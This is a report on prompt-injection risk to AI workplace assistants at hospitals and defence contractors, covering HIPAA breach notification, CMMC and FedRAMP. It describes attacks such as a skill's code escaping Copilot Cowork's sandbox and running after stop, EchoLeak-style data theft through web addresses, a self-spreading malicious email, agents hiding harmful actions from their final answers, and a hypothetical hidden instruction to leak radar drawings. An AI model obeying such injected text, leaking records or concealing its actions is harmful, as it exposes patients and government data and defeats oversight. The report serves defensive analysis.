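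An allowlist also works only if the sandbox sends all traffic through it. PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* describes how code bundled with a skill got around the network restrictions on Microsoft's agent. While the skill produced the document comparison the user had requested, the code ran commands from the attacker's server and sent back the results. The attacker could obtain Outlook mail, SharePoint files, chat history and data from connected services. Pressing stop ended the agent's turn, but the code kept running in the background. PromptArmor reported the flaw on June 24, 2026, and Microsoft had mitigated it by August 19.

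### When approval still helps

Even a timely, accurate prompt works only if someone reads it. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Claude Code users approved about 93 percent of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This is partly reasonable, since most commands are safe. But 62 percent of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for typed commands, which suggests many find the prompts a nuisance.

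A controlled study gives more direct evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for coding work and replace one ordinary permission prompt in each session with a request to approve a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

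Anthropic published these results to support replacing most prompts with that classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with none of their own data at risk, and might have been more careful at their own jobs. On the other hand, they knew they were being evaluated and were used to technical work. An office worker would be less likely to recognise a dangerous command. When Cowork was released, Anthropic advised users to look out for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection", which Willison called unfair to people who are not programmers. Anthropic's engineers have since accepted much of that criticism, writing in May that where approval needs expertise the typical user lacks, administrators should set a fixed boundary instead.

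Some approvals may be worth keeping if tools ask for them less often and ask about things the user can judge. Claude Code users reject only 3 percent of requests to run a single command but 39 percent of the plans Claude presents before starting work, so they evidently read some of what they are asked to approve. The comparison is imperfect because a user may reject a plan as poor work without considering whether it is safe.

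OpenAI applies the same idea to data leaving a conversation. *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes a check called Safe Url, which looks for cases where information from the conversation would go to a third party. In these cases, which OpenAI calls rare, ChatGPT either blocks the transmission or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. An employee who cannot interpret a command can still recognise a customer's bank details and know not to send them to a stranger. The protection depends on detection, because a leak that the check misses produces no prompt.

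## Why are organisations with regulated data more exposed?

Hospitals, insurers and government contractors use many of the same AI assistants as other companies, so they have the same vulnerabilities. They are more exposed because their staff can open large numbers of other people's records and have to read documents sent by strangers. A theft also does more damage because much of the data concerns patients or belongs to the government.

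### An assistant inherits every permission its user has

Copilot's permission check is only as good as the permissions themselves. Microsoft describes two common mistakes. Staff upload a file without checking who can open the folder, or they share it with a large group instead of naming individuals.

Files shared too widely used to do less harm because people rarely came across them. Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* gives the example of a site holding sensitive HR documents that everyone in a company could open. The site might go unnoticed when employees had to browse to it, but Copilot brings up its contents when someone asks a relevant question. Microsoft calls oversharing the "single largest data security risk" in deploying Copilot. It also warns that one clean-up isn't enough, because staff keep creating files, joining groups and sending links.

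Microsoft's guidance is mainly about curious colleagues and criminals who take over an employee's account. Prompt injection can give similar access to an outsider with no account. An agent can search for valuable material on its own, so the outsider does not need to know that a misplaced file exists.

A misplaced file is more likely to contain patients' details at a hospital than at other organisations, though Microsoft does not suggest that hospitals or contractors are more careless with permissions.

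### An example: the hospital scheduler

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a scheduler books appointments for a hospital's heart clinic. The scheduler's AI assistant can search 12,000 messages and 800 files in the clinic's shared folder. The messages identify 4,000 patients and the files identify 6,000. Since 3,000 patients appear in both, the messages and files together identify 7,000 people.

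Last year, someone in the billing department saved a spreadsheet of 45,000 patients to a site that all staff can open. The scheduler has never seen it. The spreadsheet includes 5,000 of the 7,000 patients already counted, so it adds 40,000 and brings the total to 47,000.

| What the assistant can open | Messages | Files | Patients identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the scheduler can open | 12,000 | 801 | 47,000 |
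| The same, without the billing spreadsheet | 12,000 | 800 | 7,000 |
| Only the last 90 days of mail and current referrals | 1,000 | 150 | 1,000 |

Correcting the permissions on one file reduces the number of patients whose data is exposed by 85 percent without affecting the scheduler's work. Restricting the assistant to recent material lowers the number further, but the scheduler has to look up older appointments by hand.

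These totals are upper limits, and many attacks would take far less. An attack like EchoLeak, which can take only what fits in a web address, might get the details of a few patients at a time. An attack like the one on Claude Cowork, which took the largest file available, might well get the whole spreadsheet.

Narrower access does not prevent the injection itself, because a malicious referral letter that arrived this week would be among the 150 files the assistant can still open.

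### Reading strangers' documents is part of the job

Every company receives CVs and invoices from people it does not know, but in regulated organisations, handling documents from outsiders is often a core part of the work. Hospitals receive referrals from doctors they have never dealt with, insurers receive claims from the public, and government buyers receive bids from new suppliers.

Staff then have to compare these documents with private records. A scheduler checks a referral against the patient's history, and a contracting officer compares one supplier's bid with its rivals' bids. An assistant that helps with either task needs both the outsider's text and the private data in its context window, so the task itself creates two of Willison's three conditions for theft. PromptArmor's attack on Notion AI used a candidate's CV to exploit this kind of task.

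Government contracting staff already use AI productivity tools. DefenseScoop (June 2026) published a photo of a contracting officer at Fort Hood, a US Army base in Texas, who used generative AI "to streamline contract support".

Outsiders' text can also arrive in less obvious forms, such as shared documents and calendar entries. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* describes GeminiJack, an attack in which instructions in either one made Google's enterprise search tool send data out. Google later separated two of its products to address the problem.

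Reddy and Gujral's proposed rule would stop an assistant from using mail from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects, but it would be hard to apply in a referral office. A list of known senders would not be fully safe either. Help Net Security describes Morris II, a proof of concept in which a malicious email entered the database of an AI email assistant, which then wrote new emails containing the same instructions and sensitive information. A hospital could receive such an email from a clinic it has worked with for years.

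### How many people one flaw can reach

When thousands of employees share a platform, a single flaw affects all of them. In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) told investors that it had more than 30 million paid Copilot seats. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm, put the total at 20 million a quarter earlier and estimated that about 7 percent of commercial Microsoft 365 customers now had a paid Copilot licence. Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results*, reported that Microsoft 365 had 470 million paid seats by October, which leaves room for many more Copilot seats. Microsoft gave no new Copilot total that month, but Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, reported that the number of customers with more than 50,000 Copilot seats had grown more than eightfold in a year.

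Several of the largest customers for AI productivity tools hold regulated data. NHS England announced Copilot for 505,000 clinicians and support staff after a trial with more than 30,000 workers in 90 organisations. The Pentagon runs its own platform, GenAI.mil, which started with Google's Gemini in December 2025, and has since announced the addition of ChatGPT and Grok (Fortune, 2026).

| Organisations | Reported figure | Date | What the figure counts |
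|---|---|---|---|
| NHS England | 505,000 | June 2026 | Staff due to receive Copilot |
| University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, Boeing and Wells Fargo | 60,000 or more each | July 2026 | Copilot seats bought |
| The Pentagon | 1.7 million of about 3 million staff | August 2026 | Users of GenAI.mil |
| US states and territories | 82 percent of 51 chief information officers | 2025 | Officials who said employees used generative AI in daily work |

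The state figure comes from a survey by NASCIO, the association of state chief information officers, and was up from 53 percent a year earlier. An official could answer yes if only some state employees used AI, so the figure does not mean that 82 percent of them do.

Exposure depends partly on how many licensed employees actually use Copilot, because attacks like EchoLeak work only when an employee asks the assistant something. Digital Trends reported surveys in which only 20 to 30 percent of licensed Copilot seats were in use in a given week, while Microsoft told investors that average weekly engagement was on par with Outlook and Teams. Both could be true if Microsoft's average covers only people who use Copilot.

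A fault in Copilot Chat in early 2026 showed how widely one error can spread. The tool was summarising sent and draft emails that their authors had labelled confidential, even where the employer had set up data loss prevention (DLP) software, which is meant to detect sensitive data and block its use or transfer. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*, Microsoft identified the fault on January 21 and began to release a fix in early February. TahawulTech reported that Microsoft's notice also appeared on a support dashboard for NHS workers in England, though the NHS said that the summaries stayed with the emails' authors and no patient information was exposed.

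This was a coding error, not a prompt injection, and no outsider was involved. But it disabled the same safeguard for many organisations at once, and customers could not fix it themselves. The shared platform also helped with the fix. Microsoft told DIGIT it had deployed an update to enterprise customers worldwide.

A large workforce also gives an attacker more chances. Suppose a malicious email works on one recipient in 1,000, again an invented figure. An attacker who sends it to 5,000 employees can expect five successes, and sending it costs almost nothing. In practice the results would probably cluster, because employees share the same model and filters, so wording that fails against one is likely to fail against most. Each success exposes only the data that employee can open.

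### Stolen records cannot be replaced

When PromptArmor extracted a key from Slack AI, the key's owner could cancel it and create another. A hospital can't replace a patient's diagnosis or date of birth, and a contractor can't make its bid secret again once a rival has seen it. They also can't treat the theft as a purely internal matter, because hospitals have duties under HIPAA and contractors have duties under their government contracts.

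To meet those duties, the organisation first has to notice the theft and then work out what data was taken, and both can be difficult. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which participants usually had to make an agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in its final answer. They succeeded 8,648 times. Most agents keep a record of their actions, but the researchers consider these records too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. A record may also lack important details, as Copilot Cowork's activity log did.

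### When reputation takes the place of a test

Buyers often judge a product by who else uses it. According to Breached.company, a security consultant's website, more than half of the Fortune 500 companies use Notion, and its customers include Amazon, Nike and Uber. Yet when PromptArmor reported the flaw in Notion AI in December 2025, Notion closed the report as "Not Applicable" and fixed the problem only after PromptArmor published it. Superhuman treated its own flaw as a security incident straight away. A buyer could not have predicted from a list of famous customers which company would respond better, and those customers may have taken reassurance from each other.

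Security certificates can be similarly misleading. They are evidence only about the controls the auditor examined, and the auditor may not have tested whether a hostile email could mislead the model.

A familiar supplier has a further advantage, because a hospital that already keeps its mail with Microsoft may regard Copilot as part of a service it has approved. Microsoft argues in a paper that rival AI tools that read SharePoint files through connectors can carry a greater risk than Copilot of leaking data or bypassing the customer's policies. Those connectors deserve scrutiny, but Microsoft has a commercial interest in the comparison, and EchoLeak and ReLeak took data from Copilot itself.

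Results also vary widely between well-known suppliers. Dziemian and colleagues found that all 13 models in the competition were vulnerable. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were not reliably more resistant. Newer models have since replaced both. Participants could see the conversation they were attacking, which real attackers rarely can, so the rates probably overstate everyday risk. Even so, the seventeenfold difference suggests that a buyer cannot judge a model's resistance by its supplier's name.

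### Are large organisations better protected?

Large organisations have some advantages. They can employ security teams to correct permissions and investigate alerts, and many keep detailed logs. Microsoft told investors that Purview, its compliance software, had audited more than 50 billion Copilot interactions. That figure shows that records exist, but not how many injections anyone found in them.

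Large customers can also bargain. Directions on Microsoft reported that many customers were getting discounts of 20 to 40 percent on Copilot, which suggests they have bargaining power over price. A customer with 60,000 seats could use that power to ask for security test results or better logs. A small medical practice holds the same kind of data but is unlikely to have that influence or a security team.

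Even a good security team may struggle to keep up when there are too many tools to examine one at a time. By April 2026, defence officials had created 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil, according to DefenseScoop, about four months after the platform opened.

### What happens when an employer refuses a tool

An organisation could avoid these risks by refusing to adopt AI assistants, but employees may then use their own. Wolters Kluwer (2026) commissioned an online survey of 518 US healthcare providers and administrators in December 2025. Forty percent reported encountering unauthorised AI tools at work, and nearly 20 percent reported using them. EMARKETER's *Unapproved AI use in hospitals grows as doctors seek faster workflows* puts the share who had used them at 17 percent. About one respondent in ten had used such a tool for direct patient care.

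Surveys of other workers give higher figures. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in June that 66 percent of office workers admitted to secretly using banned AI tools. *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026) reported in October that half of workers used unapproved tools every month.

These numbers are rough. The two general surveys are linked to technology suppliers, PagerDuty and Ricoh, and Wolters Kluwer sells approved software to hospitals. All three could benefit from concern about unapproved tools. The questions also differ, so someone who once tried a banned tool might count in one survey but not in another. Employees may under-report behaviour that could get them into trouble, which would make the true figures higher.

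The incentive to use AI is easier to establish. Half of Wolters Kluwer's respondents cited a need for faster workflows, and NHS England's trial found that Copilot could save staff an average of 43 minutes a day. Wolters Kluwer warns that clinicians who have no say in which tools are approved may secretly return to the ones they prefer. However, its survey did not compare hospitals that offer approved tools with hospitals that don't, so it cannot show how much unapproved use results from not offering them. Hale's report suggests that supplying tools is not enough to end unapproved use, because employees were working around their employers even as companies brought in more AI.

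The risk from an unapproved tool depends on what the employee connects it to. An employee who pastes a referral letter into a public chatbot discloses that letter to its provider, but a hidden instruction in the letter cannot make the chatbot read the hospital's other files. If the employee connects the chatbot to a work mailbox, it may be able to read as much mail as an approved assistant could, and the employer may have no log of the conversations.

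## What do health-privacy rules require?

HIPAA covers the use of an AI assistant by regulating the organisation that uses it and the company that supplies it. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) writes the detailed rules, and its Office for Civil Rights enforces them. The Privacy Rule limits who may use or receive PHI, the Security Rule requires safeguards for electronic PHI, and the Breach Notification Rule sets out whom to tell after a leak. All three rules are older than workplace AI assistants, so hospitals have to work out how the general duties apply to these tools.

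### Who has to comply

HIPAA applies mainly to "covered entities", which are health plans, clearinghouses that convert health data between formats, and providers such as hospitals, dentists and pharmacies. A provider is covered only if it sends information electronically for certain standard transactions, such as billing an insurer. Medicare and the military's health programmes count as health plans, so HIPAA also applies to parts of government.

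A business associate is an outside company that handles PHI while helping a covered entity with its work. The two must sign a business associate agreement (BAA), which sets out what the company will do and requires it to protect the data. The company is also directly liable to the government under parts of HIPAA.

An AI vendor that processes a hospital's mail or records almost certainly meets this definition. Under 2016 HHS guidance, a cloud company that stores PHI is a business associate even if the data is encrypted and the company has no key, according to National Law Review. An AI assistant has to read the text to summarise it, so its vendor has more access than a cloud company without the key.

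A business associate that uses a cloud service for PHI needs its own BAA with that service, according to the law firm Hunton. A start-up whose note-writing tool sends PHI to another company's model therefore needs a BAA with whoever runs the model. JD Supra's *OCR Issues Guidance on HIPAA and Cloud Computing* mentions a settlement between the Office for Civil Rights and a covered entity that had no BAA with a cloud company holding data on more than 3,000 people. A clinician who pastes a referral letter into a personal chatbot account creates a similar problem, because the chatbot's provider has no BAA with the hospital.

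HIPAA does not apply when patients upload their own records to an app whose maker is neither a covered entity nor a business associate, though the Federal Trade Commission enforces similar breach rules for vendors of personal health records. More records may soon leave HIPAA's protection this way. A Privacy Rule update published in November 2026 makes it free for patients to send records to such apps, according to Pennic (2026) in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*. The update takes effect on January 19, 2027, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, and covered entities have another 180 days to comply. They also get extra time to amend some BAAs, and hospitals could use those amendments to ask for terms on AI.

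A business associate agreement (BAA) settles who is responsible, but it doesn't change how a model responds to a hostile email. EchoLeak would have worked just as well against a hospital that had signed one.

### Where outside text enters clinical tools

Healthcare staff use specialised AI tools as well as ordinary office assistants, and outsiders' text reaches each by a different path.

| Tool | What it does | Where outside text can enter |
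|---|---|---|
| Visit-note writer | Listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note | Speech in the room, plus intake forms and old records if the tool reads them |
| Record-system assistant | Summarises a patient's chart and drafts replies to patients | Patients' messages, referral letters and records from other hospitals |
| General office assistant sold with a BAA | Works with mail, files and calendars | Any incoming email, attachment, shared document or invitation |

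A note-writing tool that works from one consultation and can only save a draft to that patient's chart gives an attacker little to steal and few ways to get it out. An assistant that drafts replies to patients is more exposed, because if a patient's message contains hidden instructions, the reply can carry data back to the person who wrote them. A clinician who reads each draft carefully may catch another patient's details in it. A general office assistant usually has the widest access to data and the most ways to send it out, and a business associate agreement (BAA) does not change either.

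Prompt injection can also harm patients without any theft. For example, text in a referral letter might cause an assistant to leave an allergy out of a summary. The Security Rule protects the integrity of records as well as their confidentiality, so a hospital should plan for such errors as well as theft. But if a clinical model gives bad advice after an injection in a test, that is weak evidence that the product would leak records, because theft also requires access to other people's data and a way to send it out.

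### Risk analysis, minimum access and logs

The Security Rule requires an "accurate and thorough assessment" of the risks to all the electronic PHI an organisation holds. Under HHS guidance, the organisation must locate the data, identify threats and weaknesses, check its existing safeguards, estimate how likely each threat is and how much harm it would do, and document the results. HHS prescribes no method or timetable, but says it is good practice to analyse new technology while planning its adoption.

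The analysis must cover "reasonably anticipated" threats. After EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak, a hospital that uses Copilot would struggle to argue that prompt injection was unforeseeable. It might still rate the likelihood as low, but it would have to record why. In the example of the heart clinic's scheduler, a thorough analysis should also have found the billing spreadsheet, since the first step is to locate the data.

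The Office for Civil Rights has prioritized enforcement against missing risk analyses since October 2024. By April 2025 it had reached eight settlements worth nearly $900,000, according to National Law Review's *HHS-OCR Risk Analysis Enforcement Initiative Continues Under New Administration* (2025). The settlements averaged about $110,000, a serious cost for a small practice but a minor one for a large hospital group.

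The Privacy Rule also limits access to PHI. HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement* explains that a covered entity must take reasonable steps to restrict PHI to what a purpose requires. The entity's policies must identify which groups of staff need access, to which types of information and under what conditions. Records that one provider sends to another for treatment are exempt. HHS's *Won't the HIPAA Privacy Rule's minimum necessary restrictions impede the delivery* explains that the limit applies to treatment within a hospital. Hospitals have a lot of discretion, though, and may give doctors and nurses the entire record if their policy states and justifies this.

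A scheduler does not need the billing spreadsheet, so saving it where all staff could open it was probably a violation even before the hospital bought an assistant. The rule is harder to apply when a doctor who may open any chart uses an assistant to answer one patient's message, because the assistant needs only that patient's chart. HHS wrote its explanation of the rule in 2002 and 2003 about people and their job duties. Limiting an assistant to the records it needs for each task would suit the rule's purpose, but that is an interpretation, and a hospital's lawyers could disagree.

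The Security Rule also requires organisations to record and examine activity in systems that contain electronic PHI, but largely lets them decide what to log. When a nurse opens a chart, it may be enough to record the nurse's name, the time and the patient. To investigate a prompt injection, the hospital also needs to know what text the assistant read, which tools it used and what it sent. Copilot Cowork's log would omit the content of the message, which is the most important part.

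### The proposed Security Rule update

In January 2025 HHS proposed replacing much of this flexibility with fixed requirements, but the proposal was still not law in December 2026. HHS had projected a final rule for May 2026, but the federal regulatory agenda now lists it as a "long-term action" with a projected date of July 2027, according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns that such dates are "not set in stone". Alston & Bird's *HHS Office for Civil Rights Delays Final HIPAA Security Rule Until 2027* (2026) says the proposal may go ahead "in some form".

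Some safeguards are currently "addressable", meaning an organisation may use an equivalent measure or document why the safeguard is unreasonable in its case. The proposal would make nearly all of them compulsory. It would also require an inventory of the technology that affects electronic PHI and a map of how the data moves, both updated at least once a year. Business associates would have to confirm in writing every year that they have the required technical safeguards.

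The proposed inventory and map would probably be the most useful changes for AI tools. A hospital would have to list its assistants and trace where their data goes, which could reveal a forgotten connector. The proposal also calls for yearly penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system, but a hospital could test its network thoroughly without checking how its assistant responds to a hostile email.

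The stronger encryption and login checks in the proposed HIPAA security rule would do little against prompt injection, because the assistant works for an employee who has already logged in, and it reads text after decryption. The requirements are also unsettled. The EHR Association (2026), in *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”*, objects that the proposal requires encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any. The association represents makers of electronic health record systems, which would have to meet the standards.

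### A worked case: the clinic's mailbox

Suppose a clinic near the Ohio-Kentucky border uses an assistant that can send email. On February 15, 2027, a hidden instruction in a stranger's message causes the assistant to summarise the receptionist's mailbox and send the summary to an unknown address. The mailbox identifies 620 patients, 480 living in Ohio and 140 in Kentucky. The clinic's IT manager discovers the message on March 3.

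Under HHS's *Breach Notification Rule*, a clinic must treat a disclosure that the Privacy Rule does not permit as a breach unless it can demonstrate a low probability that someone has compromised the data. Nobody has to prove that a patient suffered harm.

HIPAA makes exceptions for some honest mistakes by staff, accidental disclosures between authorised colleagues, and cases where the recipient could not have kept the information. None of these covers an email to a stranger. HIPAA also exempts data encrypted to HHS's standard, but that exemption does not apply here because the assistant sent a readable summary, even though the clinic's mail may be encrypted in storage.

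To overturn the presumption, the clinic would have to assess at least four factors:

| Factor | In this case |
|---|---|
| The type and amount of PHI, and how easily someone could identify the patients | The summary contains names and reasons for appointments |
| Who received it | An unknown person who deliberately obtained it |
| Whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it | The message reached the attacker's mailbox |
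| How far the clinic has reduced the risk | The clinic can block further messages but cannot recover this one |

All four factors count against the clinic. The result might be different if the recipient were a known security researcher who reported the flaw and gave convincing evidence that they had deleted the summary. The clinic may also skip the assessment and notify people, which could be quicker.

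#### Deadlines and the 500-person threshold

The clinic must write to affected patients "without unreasonable delay" and no later than 60 calendar days after discovering the breach. Counting from March 3, the last permissible day is May 2. But eCFR's *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information*, the government's online text of the regulation, defines the date of discovery as the first day on which any employee or agent of the clinic knew of the breach, or would have known with reasonable diligence. If the receptionist noticed the strange message on February 20 and told nobody, the deadline is April 21 instead.

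The letters must explain in plain language what happened, what types of information were involved, what patients can do to protect themselves and what the clinic is doing in response. The clinic can delay the letters if a law enforcement official states that sending them would impede a criminal investigation. If the official makes that statement orally, the delay can last no more than 30 days unless the official follows up in writing.

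Because the breach affects at least 500 people, the clinic must notify HHS at the same time as it notifies the patients. It must also notify the media if more than 500 residents of a single state or jurisdiction are affected. That requirement doesn't apply here because 480 of the patients live in Ohio and 140 in Kentucky, but it would if all 620 lived in Ohio.

If the clinic has a copy of the summary and can show that it named only 40 patients, the clinic writes to only those 40. It can report the breach to HHS with its other small breaches after the end of the year, by February 29, 2028.

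#### Who notifies the patients

The clinic, as the covered entity, is ultimately responsible for notifying patients, though it may delegate the task to the vendor, its business associate. When a breach happens "at or by" the vendor, the vendor must tell the clinic within 60 days of discovering it and, where possible, identify the affected patients.

Unless the vendor legally counts as the clinic's agent, the clinic's 60-day period normally starts when the vendor tells it about the breach. The vendor has up to 60 days to do that, so patients could wait 120 days from the vendor's discovery. If the vendor is an agent, its knowledge counts as the clinic's, and both periods start together. A business associate agreement (BAA) can set a much shorter deadline for the vendor.

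It may also be unclear whether the breach happened at the vendor. EchoLeak used both the employee's browser and a Microsoft server, while ReLeak's saved-file attack used only Microsoft's servers. A clinic and its vendor could argue over such cases, so it would help if the BAA required the vendor to report any injection that exposes PHI, wherever the data left from.

#### When the logs cannot show what left

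Suppose instead that the log records an outgoing message but not its text. The clinic has the burden of proving either that a disclosure was not a breach or that it sent every required notice. It must notify everyone whose data it "reasonably" believes the attacker obtained. Without the text, it may have little basis for excluding any of the 620 patients whose data is in the mailbox.

That does not automatically extend to every file the assistant could have opened. Other evidence, such as the size of the message or a record of which files the assistant searched, may reduce the number of patients counted. A clinic with neither might also have to count the patients in its shared folders. The heart clinic's scheduler had messages and files that together identified 47,000 patients, so the clinic could have to send a few dozen letters or 47,000, depending on the evidence it has.

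Poor logs do not necessarily delay the notification deadline, because a clinic may be deemed to have discovered a breach that reasonable diligence would have revealed. News of a product flaw is not itself a breach, though. A breach is presumed once protected health information has been acquired, accessed, used or disclosed without permission. If Microsoft announces that it has repaired Copilot and seen no real attacks, a hospital with no sign of a leak does not have to notify its patients, but its confidence that nothing leaked depends partly on records that only Microsoft can examine.

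### European data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) imposes similar duties, and Britain has kept its own version, which applies to NHS England's use of Copilot. A hospital is usually the "controller", which decides why and how to use the data, and an AI vendor acting on its behalf is a "processor". They need a written contract and appropriate security, and they may use no more personal data than the purpose requires. The hospital must also assess the impact of high-risk uses in advance. The deadline for reporting a breach is much shorter than HIPAA's. As adopted in 2016, the GDPR requires the controller to notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk to patients is high, the hospital must also tell them without undue delay. The GDPR has no 500-person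 threshold, so a leak of one patient's psychiatric history could require both notices.

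## What do government contracting rules require?

A government contractor's duties come mostly from clauses in its contracts, whereas HIPAA applies to a hospital whatever contracts it signs. The contractor has to pass many of these clauses on to its suppliers. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, has the most developed set of clauses. Like HIPAA's rules, the main ones predate workplace AI assistants.

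### What counts as CUI

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is information that the government, or a company on its behalf, creates or holds and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. The Department of War's *About CMMC* distinguishes CUI from federal contract information (FCI), a broader and less sensitive category. FCI covers most non-public information that a contractor receives from the government or produces for it under a contract.

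An engineering drawing of a military part is often CUI, but a company's own bid usually isn't while only the company holds it, even if competitors would want to read it.

Agencies are supposed to mark CUI, but contractors complain that agencies do so inconsistently, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Poor marking matters more once an assistant can search everything. Software that blocks the transfer of sensitive files often relies on their labels, so it may miss an unlabelled drawing. An assistant's summary of a marked drawing may also be CUI, in which case the employee who saves it has to recognize this and label it.

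### How the duties reach an AI vendor

The central defence clause is DFARS 252.204-7012, from the Pentagon's supplement to the federal purchasing rules. According to Elevate, a consultancy, it requires contractors to follow the NIST SP 800-171 security standard, report cyber incidents within 72 hours, use only cloud services with adequate security for this data, and include the same clause in contracts with subcontractors who handle the data.

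If the Army hires a company to build a radar, and that company sends drawings to a machine shop, the machine shop has these duties too. It must report any incident directly to the Pentagon and give the radar company the report number.

The vendor of an AI assistant is usually a cloud provider to the contractor rather than a subcontractor, so the clause's rules for cloud providers apply. The contractor must "require and ensure" that any outside cloud provider handling the data meets security requirements equivalent to FedRAMP Moderate, a government standard for cloud services. The provider must also cooperate with incident reporting and preserve evidence. Unlike HIPAA, which binds some vendors directly, the clause makes the contractor responsible for obtaining these commitments.

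A Pentagon memo of December 2023 called for an independent assessor to confirm that the vendor's service meets the whole Moderate standard. Neither the vendor's own declaration of equivalence nor a commercial certificate such as SOC 2 replaces that assessment.

OSIbeyond's *Prompt Injection Attacks as a New Threat in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that contractors cannot use the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot or Gemini for CUI, because CMMC treats every AI tool that handles CUI as a cloud service subject to FedRAMP. OSIbeyond sells IT services to contractors, but its advice about consumer tools is sound. Its reason is too broad, because a model that a contractor runs on its own computers is not an outside cloud service. The contractor must protect that model under SP 800-171, like the rest of its network.

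### SP 800-171 and the CMMC levels

SP 800-171 contains 110 security requirements, covering areas such as logins, encryption, logs and physical access. NIST has published a third revision, but contractors must still follow the second. The Pentagon specified the second revision in May 2024 because its contract clause would otherwise have required whichever revision was newest, as Crowell & Moring's *“Miss Me with Rev. 3,” Says DoD* (2024) explains.

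The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the Pentagon's programme for checking that contractors comply with these clauses. It has three levels, but since July 2026 it has used only self-assessments.

| Level | Data | Requirements | Position in the current phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | FCI | 15 basic safeguards | Self-assessment every year, with no unmet requirements allowed |
| 2 | CUI | The 110 in SP 800-171 | Self-assessment every three years and a yearly affirmation; the contractor may have 180 days to close some gaps |
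| 3 | The most sensitive CUI | More than 130 | Government assessment suspended as a contract requirement |

Phase 1 began on November 10, 2025. Phase 2 was due to start a year later and would have required many contractors with CUI to pass an assessment by an outside company before they could win a contract, but the Pentagon suspended it on July 13, 2026. A companion memo told contracting officers to remove the outside and Level 3 assessments from new solicitations, according to Byte Back (2026).

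The Department of War's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026) gives two reasons for the pause. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said the costs were prohibitive for small businesses and there were too few assessors to meet the November deadline. By September the department had more than 1,100 responses from industry, and over half supported the pause. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported on October 27 that a task force had since outlined short- and medium-term steps.

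The pause leaves DFARS 252.204-7012 in force and does not change the November 9, 2028 date for applying CMMC more broadly. Until that date, each programme office decides whether a contract needs a CMMC level. After that, the requirement applies generally to contractors whose systems handle FCI or CUI, according to Hive Systems' *No, CMMC Wasn't Pushed to 2028*.

For now the government relies largely on contractors' own scores, with some checks by its own staff. Those scores have reached a record high, but contractors doubt them, as Poireault (2026) reported in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*. The pause makes little difference to prompt injection itself, because an outside assessor would have had no particular reason to test an assistant with a hostile document. But an assessor might well have noticed employees pasting CUI into an unapproved chatbot.

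### FedRAMP and the assistants in government clouds

FedRAMP is the US government's scheme for authorising cloud services. An independent assessor examines a service against standard controls, and agencies can then reuse the results instead of each repeating the assessment. The controls come in Low, Moderate and High sets, according to how much harm a failure would do.

An authorisation covers a particular service, not everything its maker sells. Microsoft runs separate versions of Microsoft 365 for government work, and Copilot reached them at different times. It arrived in the Government Community Cloud (GCC) in December 2024 and the Pentagon's environment in August 2025, according to Licensing School's *Microsoft 365 Copilot is now available in GCC-High*. It reached GCC High, which many defence contractors use for CUI, on December 1, 2025, according to a Microsoft announcement of the same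 title (elisabeth_jones, 2025). Microsoft says that the GCC High version adheres to FedRAMP High and the DFARS rules, and that the data stays in US data centres run by screened US personnel.

Other suppliers also offer authorised products. Google announced in March 2025 that Gemini, including the assistant in its Workspace office suite, had FedRAMP High authorisation.

Web grounding, which lets Copilot consult the web when it answers, is off by default in GCC High, according to Microsoft's announcement. Microsoft says it is also off by default in GCC, and that this is needed to keep sensitive government information inside the compliance boundary. An administrator can turn web grounding on.

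With web grounding off, Copilot doesn't take instructions from web pages it finds through search, and it doesn't put CUI into search queries. Copilot still reads email and documents from outsiders, so the setting would not have prevented an attack like EchoLeak, which did not use web search.

The GCC High version of Copilot also started with fewer features than the commercial version. Microsoft planned to add a code interpreter, connectors to outside data sources and a research agent in the first half of 2026. Cato's researchers broke out of Copilot's code sandbox that summer. A slower release gives government customers time to learn about flaws found elsewhere, but this helps only if someone checks for them before turning a feature on. A contractor would want to know from Microsoft whether the GCC High version had the same sandbox flaw and when it received the fix.

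### A hidden instruction in a subcontractor's report

Suppose an engineer at the radar company asks an authorised assistant to summarise a test report from the machine shop. An attacker who broke into the machine shop's mailbox has added hidden text to the report, instructing the assistant to look for radar drawings and write details from them into the address of an image.

| Requirement | Effect on this attack |
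|---|---|
| Strong login checks and authorised users | None, because the engineer logged in properly |
| Encryption, US data centres and screened staff | None, because the assistant reads decrypted text for a permitted user |
| Scans for malicious code | Probably none, because the report contains only text |
| Least privilege | Does not stop the instruction, but limits which drawings the assistant can find |
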